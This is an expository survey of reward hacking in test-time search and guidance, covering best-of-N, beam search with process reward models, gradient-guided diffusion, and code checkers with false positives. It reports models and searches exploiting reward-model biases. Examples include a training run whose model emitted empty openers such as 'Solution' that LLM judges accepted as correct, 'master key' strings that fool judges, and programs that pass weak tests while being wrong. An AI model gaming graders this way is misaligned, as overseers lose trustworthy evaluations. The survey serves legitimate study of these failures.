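Selecting the highest-scoring output can also go wrong when the outputs are robot actions. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, steered a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a simulated robot arm. Every few steps, the model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

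Khattar and colleagues scored with a simulator rather than a learned model, and they deliberately added errors to it. They either added noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The study therefore shows how known errors in the scores affect a search, but not how often learned scorers make errors of this size.

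Over all 60 test cases, searching with the faulty scores was better than not searching.

| Share of episodes | No search | Best of 75, faulty scores | Best of 75, accurate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety rule broken | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

With the faulty scores, safe completion improved about half as much as it could have, but violations fell only a fifth as much as they could have. On some groups of tasks, results got worse with a larger search. In one group with simulated human hands, where the scorer predicted too strong a response from the arm, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the fall from 41 safe completions to 35 could be chance. Khattar and colleagues also picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly.

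Their analysis of individual decisions is more convincing. They took decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates, discarded every candidate that the noisy scorer predicted to be unsafe, and chose the best of the rest. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when they used only the first five candidates, and in 161 when they used all 75. Part of the increase may come from decisions that the smaller search skipped because none of its five candidates looked safe. A stricter safety filter would not have helped, because the scorer predicted no violation for any of the unsafe actions chosen.

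Soft best-of-N, which chooses somewhat randomly among the high scorers, recovered some of the loss. With 75 candidates and an arm that responded too weakly in the simulator, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. The gain was similar for an arm that responded too strongly, but only 1.3 points for noisy positions, and the best setting differed for each kind of error. The 53.0% is higher than the 49.8% that best-of-N achieved with accurate scores. The difference may be chance, but even the accurate simulator simulated only five control steps ahead, so its top-scoring action was not necessarily the best for the whole task.

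Khattar and colleagues also changed the relative weights of safety and progress in the score. In the task group where safe completion had fallen to 70%, the new weights combined with soft selection raised it to 86%. Across the 57 cases not used to choose the weights, the change hardly helped when the arm was over-responsive and made results worse when it was under-responsive.

For learned scorers on robots, they cite Bakshi and Bose (2026), who used rewards learned from human preferences. Planning to maximize those rewards lowered the true return by as much as 76%, and best-of-N could do worse than taking a single action.

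### What wins a large search

Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one of their prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy that scored them was one of their smallest, with 12 million parameters.

| N | Winning answer, in brief | Proxy reward | Score from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
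| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer within ten draws and then replaced it with wrong ones. Most of the later winners read like encyclopedia entries, with a definition and some technical vocabulary. The last row also shows a weakness in the experiment, because the large model that stands in for human judgement scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. On this riddle, a human grader's scores would probably have fallen after N = 10 and not recovered.

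Wrong winning solutions in mathematics can be harder to spot. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, a girl carries a maths book and a science book of 2 pounds each, a French book of 4, an English book of 3, and a history book that weighs twice as much as the English one. The winning solution adds only the French, English and history books and gets 13 pounds. Its arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the maths and science books, which bring the total to 17. A calculator did the arithmetic for these models, so a reward model had to detect missing steps like this one and could not rely on multiplication errors to identify a bad solution.

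Cobbe and colleagues found that pairing a large base model with a small reward model worked much better than the reverse, and that the small reward model remained surprisingly effective. They took this as a sign that the reward models often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

More recent reward models have similar problems. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-N on competition mathematics with four learned reward models. With ten samples per problem, the highest-scored answer was usually less than five percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. For the smallest base model, the vote beat all four reward models.

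When Li and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty, the vote did best on the easiest ones and the reward model did best on the hardest. This makes sense because the most common answer is usually right on an easy problem and often wrong on a hard one.

Larger samples led to more switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and reward models made more of these switches than voting did. The wrong answer with the highest score was typically one that the base model gave fewer than five times. Li and colleagues argue that reward models learn from pairs that cover only a small part of the possible responses, and so misjudge unusual ones. Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. If most of the base model's mistakes are one-offs, the highest-scoring mistake will usually be one too, even if the reward model treats common and rare mistakes alike.

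Their other evidence fits the first explanation better. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs more varied. Best-of-N became less accurate, while coverage stayed about the same except at the highest temperatures. The correct answers were still in the sample, but the reward model was worse at finding them.

### Length, formatting and confidence

In open-ended writing, the features that mislead a reward model are often visible in the text. One is length, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in comparison data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", as other features that can raise a score.

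Good answers are often long and well formatted, so a test of a reward model has to separate style from substance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes one such test, RM-Bench, in which a language model rewrites detailed, formatted answers, both right and wrong, in two plainer styles, one short and one detailed. The hard part pairs a plain right answer with a more polished wrong one. A reward model that relies on polish does poorly on these pairs but well when the better answer is also the more polished one. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from pairs in which people voted against an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

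Length sometimes has only a modest effect on which response wins. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The longest response won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference, and winners were 7.5% longer than losers on average. The correlation between length and score was 0.31.

This correlation has a larger effect in a larger search. If length and score were jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.31, the winner of best-of-5 would be 0.36 standard deviations longer than an average response, and the winner of best-of-1,000 would be one standard deviation longer. Some of that extra length may be useful, but the calculation cannot show how much.

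Developers have tried to remove the bias toward long answers, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K with a wrong answer, a right answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the right answer almost three times as long. An older model could not tell right from wrong at normal length, but often preferred the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this bias, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was padded. A search guided by such a model would favour short answers, including wrong ones.

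Removing a preference for length can also strengthen other biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that the optimisation may shift towards flattery and expressed confidence. It also cites a study in which two methods for reducing the effect of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer response.

Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested were biased toward confident wording. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some short answers. Given two copies of the same wrong answer, every model scored the one without the hedge significantly higher. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Best-of-N will therefore tend to discard candidates that express doubt, which is unhelpful for a user who can't check the answer.

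Some of these preferences come from the annotators. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that human annotators systematically reward flattering responses. A reward model that also favors them is predicting its annotators' choices correctly, so more comparisons of the same kind would not correct it.

### Blank answers that pass

Language-model judges can accept outputs with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that compared each response with a reference answer, kept marking them correct.

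Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such strings, which they call master keys, as answers to the questions in five benchmarks. The strings included openers in four languages, single punctuation marks and a blank space. Each judge saw the reference answer, and the correct verdict was always "no".

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% |
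| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

When used as a judge, GPT-4o accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 36% of GSM8K problems, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 54%. This judge dates from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the flaw, because real responses almost never consist of a single colon. On real responses, the Qwen judge's verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.90.

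For the same reason, master keys threaten a small best-of-N search less than they threaten training, which can make a rare output common. They matter more when correct solutions are also rare. Suppose a base model solves a problem in one draw out of a thousand and stops after an empty opener at the same rate. If the judge accepts every correct solution, half of the empty openers and nothing else, a third of the outputs it accepts will be empty openers.

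This particular flaw is fairly easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted the master keys 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with people as closely as GPT-4o did.

Changes to the procedure were less dependable. Asking the Qwen judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts cut its average acceptance rate on one general benchmark from 51% to 5%, but raised it on GSM8K from 88% to 96%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it only compared the response with the reference, cut the GSM8K rate to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

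## What changes when the reward acts before the output is finished?

A stored answer can be used to check the final answer of a maths solution, but not whether its third line is likely to lead to a correct one. Methods that steer during generation, such as beam search, therefore usually rely on a learned estimate of how promising the partial solution is, even when a checker is used on the finished output.

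Developers train two kinds of model to score unfinished output. A value model predicts how likely the base model is to reach a correct answer from the current fragment, while a process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are right. These predictions can differ. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later step may repair an earlier mistake, and that a correct final answer does not show that every step was valid.

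### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues use their three-letter problem, in which the checker rejects any string containing a c, to show what happens when the estimates are slightly wrong. The exact value of a fragment without a c depends only on its length, so token-by-token reweighting should choose a and b half the time each. Suppose that a learned value function overstates the value of every fragment ending in a by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The probability of choosing a then becomes

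$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

With ε = 0.1, this is 52.4%, which is hardly noticeable in a single letter. But the same error recurs at every position. In a string of $H$ letters, the number of a's is too high by about $\varepsilon H/4$ on average, while its standard deviation is only about $\sqrt{H}/2$. Their ratio is $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/2$, so the error becomes easier to detect as the string gets longer.

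Rohatgi and colleagues measure the drift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They prove that the drift is at least of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it approaches its maximum of 1. The table gives approximate values for ε = 0.1.

| Length of string | Extra a's on average | Standard deviation of the number of a's | Total variation distance |
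|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

All these strings pass the check, because the learned values still rule out every c. The error changes which correct strings the user receives, which matters if the user wants variety or natural text.

In another of the paper's examples, the reward also falls short. A model writes a string of 0s and 1s, the reward is the share of 1s, and the tilted distribution makes each digit a 1 with probability 73%. The learned value function is correct except that it lags by one digit, and no estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.9. Because of the lag, it gives the same value to both candidates for the next digit, so steering leaves the probability of a 1 at the base model's 50%.

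The errors build up in both examples because the value estimates are inconsistent. A fragment's value should equal the average value of its continuations, weighted by the base model's probabilities, but here it does not. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not grow with length if the learned values are consistent, even when they are the exact values for a slightly wrong reward. The usual training method does not enforce consistency because it fits each fragment's value separately to the rewards of sampled completions.

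### Deleting tokens as well as adding them

The lagging value function still contains useful information, since it reveals whether the previous digit was a good choice. An algorithm can use that information only if it can go back. VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, adds this ability to token-by-token reweighting. At each move, it either deletes the last token or adds a new one, choosing at random in proportion to these weights:

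- *Delete the last token:* $\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$, the estimated value of the current fragment.
- *Add token $y_{h+1}$:* $\pi(y_{h+1} \mid x, y_{1:h})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h+1})$, the base model's probability for the token times the estimated value of the longer fragment.

In the three-letter problem with ε = 0.1, VGB deletes the last letter 48.8% of the time if it is a b and 51.2% of the time if it is an a. The overestimate that makes the algorithm add too many a's also makes it delete them more often.

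Over a long run, these effects cancel exactly. The algorithm moves into any fragment $y$ about as often as it backs out of it, and both happen at a rate proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\,\hat V(x,y)$. It can leave a finished output only by deleting the last token, so the time it spends there is proportional to that output's own $\pi(y \mid x)\,\hat V(x,y)$. If the final reward is exact, $\hat V(x,y)$ equals $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ for finished outputs, and they follow the tilted distribution even if $\hat V$ is wrong for unfinished fragments.

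This method takes more computation than token-by-token reweighting. If every estimate is within a fixed factor of the exact value, the number of moves needed grows roughly with the square of the length. A run can also end on an unfinished fragment, and repeating runs until one ends on a finished output makes the total roughly cubic. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a change that would make the total quadratic again. With that change, and leaving out constant factors, a string of 100 letters would take about 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for token-by-token reweighting. Rejection sampling on whole strings would need far more.

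A checker matters here because it can supply the exact final reward. If the final reward is also an estimate, VGB is no longer guaranteed to reach the right distribution. The weaker guarantee is that, for nearly all the outputs the tilted distribution would produce, VGB's probability is lower than the tilted distribution's by at most a factor proportional to the output's length. Even this requires a limit on the estimates' average error, measured as a ratio. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful result if all that is known is that the average squared error, which training usually minimises, is small.

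VGB's gains in the language-model experiments were modest. In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, and an exact check ensured that every returned test case was valid. VGB came closer to the correct mix of lengths than token-by-token reweighting, with an error of 70 against 92. But it was no better on the mix of data types, and the share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%.

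### When beam search discards the right answer

Beam search cannot return to a fragment it has dropped, so if it drops every fragment that could lead to a correct answer, even a perfect checker at the end has no correct answer to accept. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to solve problems from GSM8K and MATH. A value model or a process reward model then guided a step-level beam search, which tried eight continuations of each fragment it had kept.

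Beam search was compared with repeated sampling that produced the same number of finished solutions. The measure was coverage, which credits a method if any of its solutions is correct. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. By the time each produced 16, search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the value model at only four solutions.

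The losses were larger on harder problems. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For the last row, Yu and colleagues left the hardest level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
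| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Comparing methods at the same number of finished solutions favours beam search, because it generates about eight times as much text per solution. With one solution each, beam search beat a single independent attempt, but it had eight candidates to choose from at each step. With 32 solutions each, it did worse than independent attempts, despite generating about as much text as 256 of them.

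To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search with the value model failed to solve. They completed each fragment 4 or 16 times and counted a fragment as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search had generated valid fragments at some step and kept none of them. Trying more continuations while keeping the same number of fragments did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

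Choosing fragments at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, reduced these mistakes. It raised the share of steps at which a valid fragment was kept by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by up to 12 on the MATH levels left out of training. Yu and colleagues did not report how many more problems this solved.

Errors in the scores may not explain the whole gap in coverage. Solutions from one beam search often share their early steps, so 32 of them can cover fewer approaches than 32 independent attempts would, even with accurate scores.

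### Why a process reward model can still help

Dalal and colleagues reached a more favourable result in March 2026. They ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in subjects including maths, medicine and logic. At width 4, the search kept four fragments and tried four continuations of each, giving 16 candidates per step. They ranked the candidates either with a process reward model or by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that generated it. The table shows the accuracy of the returned answer.

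| Base model | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71.7% → 75.1% | 71.3% → 71.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.2% → 65.4% | 59.7% → 54.3% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 42.3% → 51.2% | 42.4% → 38.5% |

The process reward model added 3.4 to 8.9 points. Perplexity made no difference for Qwen and appears to have lowered accuracy for the other two models, although the standard error of Llama's accuracy at width 4 was 3.4 points.

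The two studies are consistent. Yu and colleagues also found that search guided by a process reward model beats a single attempt. Dalal and colleagues made that comparison but did not compare the search with 16 independent attempts, and they stopped at width 4 because a run on one subject at that width took about a week on one graphics processor. The decline that Yu and colleagues found came with more solutions. Coverage also counts a problem as solved if one of 32 solutions is correct, on the assumption that a checker will find it, while Dalal and colleagues counted only the answer that the search returned. A user without a checker may prefer a search that improves the returned answer, even if independent attempts would contain more correct answers.

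The difference probably doesn't come from a better process reward model, since both teams used models trained on data from the same project, Math-Shepherd.

Records of individual searches help explain why perplexity failed. On biology questions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 63.0% with no search to 59.7% at width 4. The top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections, and in one case a path to a wrong answer scored 0.009 better than the path to the right one. Dalal and colleagues attribute the difference between perplexity and the process reward model to noise. Their formula for the largest useful pool fits that account, but they didn't measure the noise in either score, so the experiment doesn't test the formula.

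A more basic problem with perplexity is that a model can assign a higher probability to a wrong step than to the right one. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) studies a search that ranks fragments by the base model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. Its guarantees assume that, at every length, the beginning of the best answer is more probable than any other fragment. The paper also constructs a case where this assumption fails and a search that keeps one fragment discards the best answer at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many samples it draws.

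A small sample can fail to show that the right token is the most probable one. In an example constructed by He and colleagues, each right token has a probability of 1%, and 625 draws per fragment still leave at least a 50% chance of losing the best answer. With so many rare tokens, a few appear often enough by chance to displace the right one. Dropping tokens that appear too rarely in the sample greatly reduces the number of draws needed. The example requires a vocabulary of far more than 100 million tokens, so it exaggerates the danger for ordinary language models. It may be more realistic for whole reasoning steps, which can vary much more than single tokens.

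### Process reward models since DeepSeek-R1

The most influential argument against using process reward models in training came from DeepSeek's report on R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning tasks mainly with rules that checked the final answer and its format, and gave three reasons for not using a process reward model. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned process reward is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek accepted that such models were good at reranking answers and helping guided search, but found that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the added computation.

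Later work has had more success. Gan and colleagues built a process reward model that allows for mistakes and repairs. For each step $t$, it estimates the probability $a_t$ that the step breaks a sound argument and the probability $b_t$ that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the argument is sound after the step is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - a_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,b_t$$

If an argument is 90% likely to be sound, and the next step has a 5% chance of breaking a sound argument and a 30% chance of repairing an unsound one, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 88.5%. Because each probability depends on the previous one, a label for the final answer also helps train the estimates for earlier steps. Developers can get these labels from a checker with little effort, so the method needs fewer human judgements of individual steps.

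Gan and colleagues compared this model with others on 500 MATH problems. The base model had 1.7 billion parameters and solved 65.8% of the problems in a single attempt. The beam search kept four fragments and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each.

| Training of the reward model | Best-of-N, average for N = 8 to 128 | Beam search with 4, 8 and 12 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for steps only | 76.0% | 62.3%, 59.8%, 61.4% |
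| Labels for final answers only | 77.9% | 73.1%, 75.2%, 74.9% |
| Both, with breaks and repairs | 78.3% | 76.0%, 78.6%, 79.8% |

The reward model trained only on step labels added about 10 points when it chose among finished solutions, but made the base model worse when it guided the search. So a test on finished solutions can miss errors that matter during generation. Results with the new model improved as the search widened, but the best was only slightly better than its best-of-N average. Guided search and best-of-N used different amounts of computation, so the table can't show which is more efficient.

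The new process rewards also helped in training. Gan and colleagues used them only when every sampled answer to a problem had failed the check, since a pass/fail reward gives no guidance then. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 59.2% to 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for training on the check alone. Of six other learned rewards used in the same way, the best reached 63.3%, and the one trained only on step labels left the model slightly less accurate than before training. DeepSeek's caution still seems reasonable for most process reward models, but its result in early 2025 did not show that the approach could never work.

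### Borrowing a gradient from a learned model

Gradient guidance depends even more on a learned reward, because a pass/fail program usually gives a gradient of zero. Some learned rewards can't provide a gradient either. Uehara and colleagues give the example of molecular reward models whose inputs are features such as molecular fingerprints. The gradient can't pass through the calculation of those features.

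Developers can train a differentiable network to predict the final reward before the output is finished. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) does this for two rewards that have no gradients. One is GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects and arrangement described in the prompt. The other checks whether text in the image matches the requested text. Its critic network predicts the reward from the noisy, unfinished image, and the critic's gradient steers each generation step.

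Other critics score a prediction of the finished image. Early in generation, this prediction is blurry and unlike the images the critics learned from. Liang and colleagues trained the same image model with several critics, using a learned measure of human preference as the reward. Training with their own critic gave a reward of 0.391, compared with 0.332 to 0.361 for critics that scored predicted images. They report that steering with the critic after training improved the images further. But this steering can exploit errors in the critic as well as flaws in the original reward.

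### Why gradients find adversarial images

Best-of-N can only choose among images that the base model produced. A gradient shows how to change every pixel to raise the score, even if the changes are too small for a person to see.

A rough calculation shows how powerful this is. A 512 by 512 pixel image in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers. Suppose the score is equally sensitive to each number and we change them all by the same tiny amount. Random increases and decreases mostly cancel in their effect on the score, but if every change is in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is about $\sqrt{786{,}432}$, or 887, times as large as is typical for random changes. A reward model's score may therefore rise sharply while the image looks the same to a person, or worse.

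*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the results of training with reward gradients to adversarial examples, which are inputs that mislead a model. During this training, one preference score rose while other scores and the visible quality of the images fell.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes the problem in DNO, a steering method that leaves the image model's weights fixed and uses the reward's gradient to adjust the random noise from which generation starts. Over 30 rounds of optimisation against PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences, the images filled with fine-grained noise and became badly distorted.

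Gradient guidance can also fail visibly. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) steered the image generator FLUX.1 with ImageReward, another learned measure of human preference. One prompt asked for a diorama split into two parts, and guidance produced a single dramatic scene with a miner. Another asked for an archaeologist with a brush, and the result was an unnatural scene without the brush. When the paper used a score for how blue an image is, guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image without the artist or the candles. The score measured blueness correctly, but blueness was only part of what the prompt asked for.

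### Is the gradient to blame?

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several ways of optimising the same reward, a learned score for aesthetic quality, with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. None of the methods optimised ImageReward, so it served as an independent check. The diversity measure is higher when images differ more from one another.

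| Method | Aesthetic score (optimised) | ImageReward (not optimised) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DRaFT: trains the model with reward gradients | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DDPO: trains the model without reward gradients | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DAS: searches during generation, weights fixed | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, but ImageReward fell sharply with DRaFT and rose with DAS. The gradient may not explain DRaFT's drop, since DDPO did nearly as badly without using the reward's gradient. However, DDPO's results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.01 for ImageReward. The table therefore gives better evidence for searching with fixed weights than against using gradients.

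Some researchers suspected that gradients make reward hacking worse because they show directly how the reward model's score responds to changes in the output. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this hypothesis, but in its own reinforcement learning experiments, models also exploited a wide range of rewards, producing high-scoring images with many visible flaws. Gradients may speed up the search for a reward model's errors, but a method can find them without gradients.

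Lee and colleagues' search combines both approaches. It uses gradients, where they exist, to propose several next versions of an image, then chooses among them by estimated reward. Together with training on the images it found, the search raised the aesthetic score to 9.18, while ImageReward stayed at 0.91, about the same as for the base model. However, diversity fell to 0.53, a drawback that the two quality scores did not show.

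### Steering images without gradients

Sequential Monte Carlo needs no gradient, which saves a lot of computation. *RadAG* (2026) explains that ordinary gradient guidance has to work backwards through the reward model, the image decoder and the whole generator at every step. But sequential Monte Carlo copies partial outputs, which can reduce variety.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, propose a way to steer several images without either gradients or copying. At each guided step, the method predicts the finished version of every image and finds the prediction with the highest reward. It then adds a term to the update of each image $i$ that moves it towards that best prediction:

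$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\big(\hat x_0^{\text{best}} - \hat x_0^{i}\big)$$

Here $\hat x_0^{i}$ is the predicted finished version of image $i$, $\hat x_0^{\text{best}}$ is the highest-scoring prediction, and $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level. The reward only has to rank the predictions, so it could come from a simulator or another program that has no gradient. The method came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with sequential Monte Carlo and best-of-N.

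A method that avoids gradients can still optimise the reward very strongly. Kim and colleagues prove that their rule corresponds to the limit of very strong steering, as β approaches zero. If the reward model gives its highest score to a flawed image, the method will move every other image towards it.

### Evidence that a method avoids over-optimisation

Over-optimisation also raises the reward, so researchers who claim to reduce it for image models have to offer other evidence.

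*Spectral Evolution Search* optimises for one reward model and tests the results with others. Lee and colleagues do the same with ImageReward. This would expose an image that scores well only because of a quirk in one network, but not one that scores well because of a quirk several networks share. If two reward models both give bright colours higher scores, for example, a rise in both scores does not prove that people would prefer the brighter image.

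*Are we really tilting?* proposes damped guidance, which limits reward hacking by reducing the influence of the reward's gradient. In the paper's example images, damping kept the artist and candles in the blue picture and kept the diorama split. Across its experiments, damping reduced reward hacking at least as well as a more careful eight-sample estimate of the gradient, with an eighth of the computation per step. The images make the failures easy to understand, but there are too few to show how often damping works.

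*MIRA* (2025) offers stronger evidence because it includes human evaluation. It adds a penalty to noise optimisation when the images drift from what the base model would produce. In direct comparisons with methods such as DNO, people preferred its images 80.3% of the time. This supports the claim that the penalty improves on unrestricted noise optimisation, but it does not show that stronger optimisation would remain safe.

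None of these experiments uses human judgments of the images to compare gradient guidance with gradient-free resampling at the same reward and amount of computation. Such a comparison would show more directly how much of the problem comes from the gradient.

### Reward gradients for text

Gradients can also damage text when a method applies them throughout a response. Lin and Zhang tested one such method, SEA, which uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the base model's scores for possible tokens. It often produced incoherent text. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SEA lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 39.5% to 30.7%.

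Their own method uses the gradient only to insert single tokens where the base model is uncertain, which helps keep the text coherent. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 44.1% to 54.0%, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64. Replacing only the gradient with ordinary sampling gave 52.9%, so most of the improvement did not come from the gradient.

The gradient made more difference in a safety test where the model's response was prefilled with the beginning of a harmful answer. The model continued the harmful answer in 26% of cases with the gradient and 38% without it. Sampling alone is less effective here because the base model, once it has begun a harmful answer, rarely produces a refusal for the reward model to select.

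Lin and Zhang also increased the amount of search on MMLU-Pro. With best-of-N, accuracy peaked and then fell within 48 samples, while the reward kept rising. With their method, accuracy was still rising after eight rounds of refinement at each uncertain point. They attribute this to the small number of candidates in each round, which makes extreme scores less likely. Eight rounds may also have been too few to reach a peak.

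## Can a verifiable reward be gamed too?

A checker can apply its rule perfectly and still accept a bad output if the rule doesn't test for the flaw. One task in the HumanEval benchmark is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that converts every number to an integer, so it would return 2 instead of 2.5. The solution passes all of the benchmark's tests for this task because they use only integers.

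### The limit on resampling

Suppose that 30% of a model's programs for some task are correct and pass the tests, 10% are wrong but pass anyway, and the other 60% fail. A user who keeps sampling until a program passes will get a correct one with probability

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 75\%$$

Extra draws make it more likely that something passes, but they do not change this probability. With up to N draws, the accuracy is

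$$0.75\,(1 - 0.6^N)$$

The model's accuracy is 30% with one draw, 69% with five and 74.5% with ten, but it never exceeds 75%. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will beat it, however many draws the weaker model gets. More generally, according to Stroebl and colleagues, resampling cannot make a weak model match a strong one if the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the weak model's P(correct | pass).

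Measuring this limit requires a second, stricter set of tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many hidden tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. Stroebl and colleagues sampled at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+. They used the original tests as the checker, then ran the extended tests on every program that passed. A researcher who used the original tests both to choose programs and to grade them would have missed the programs that passed those tests but failed the extended ones.

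The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, even unlimited resampling would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The accepted but wrong programs also tended to be less readable than the correct ones.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If the tests pass one in ten wrong programs, regardless of which model wrote them, a model that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy limit of 99%, while one that is right 30% of the time has a limit of 81%. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write more fragile code because they understand the tasks less well. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The scores are out of date because they come from older model families such as Llama 3.1 and Code Llama, but the limit applies to any model and any checker with false positives.

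### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

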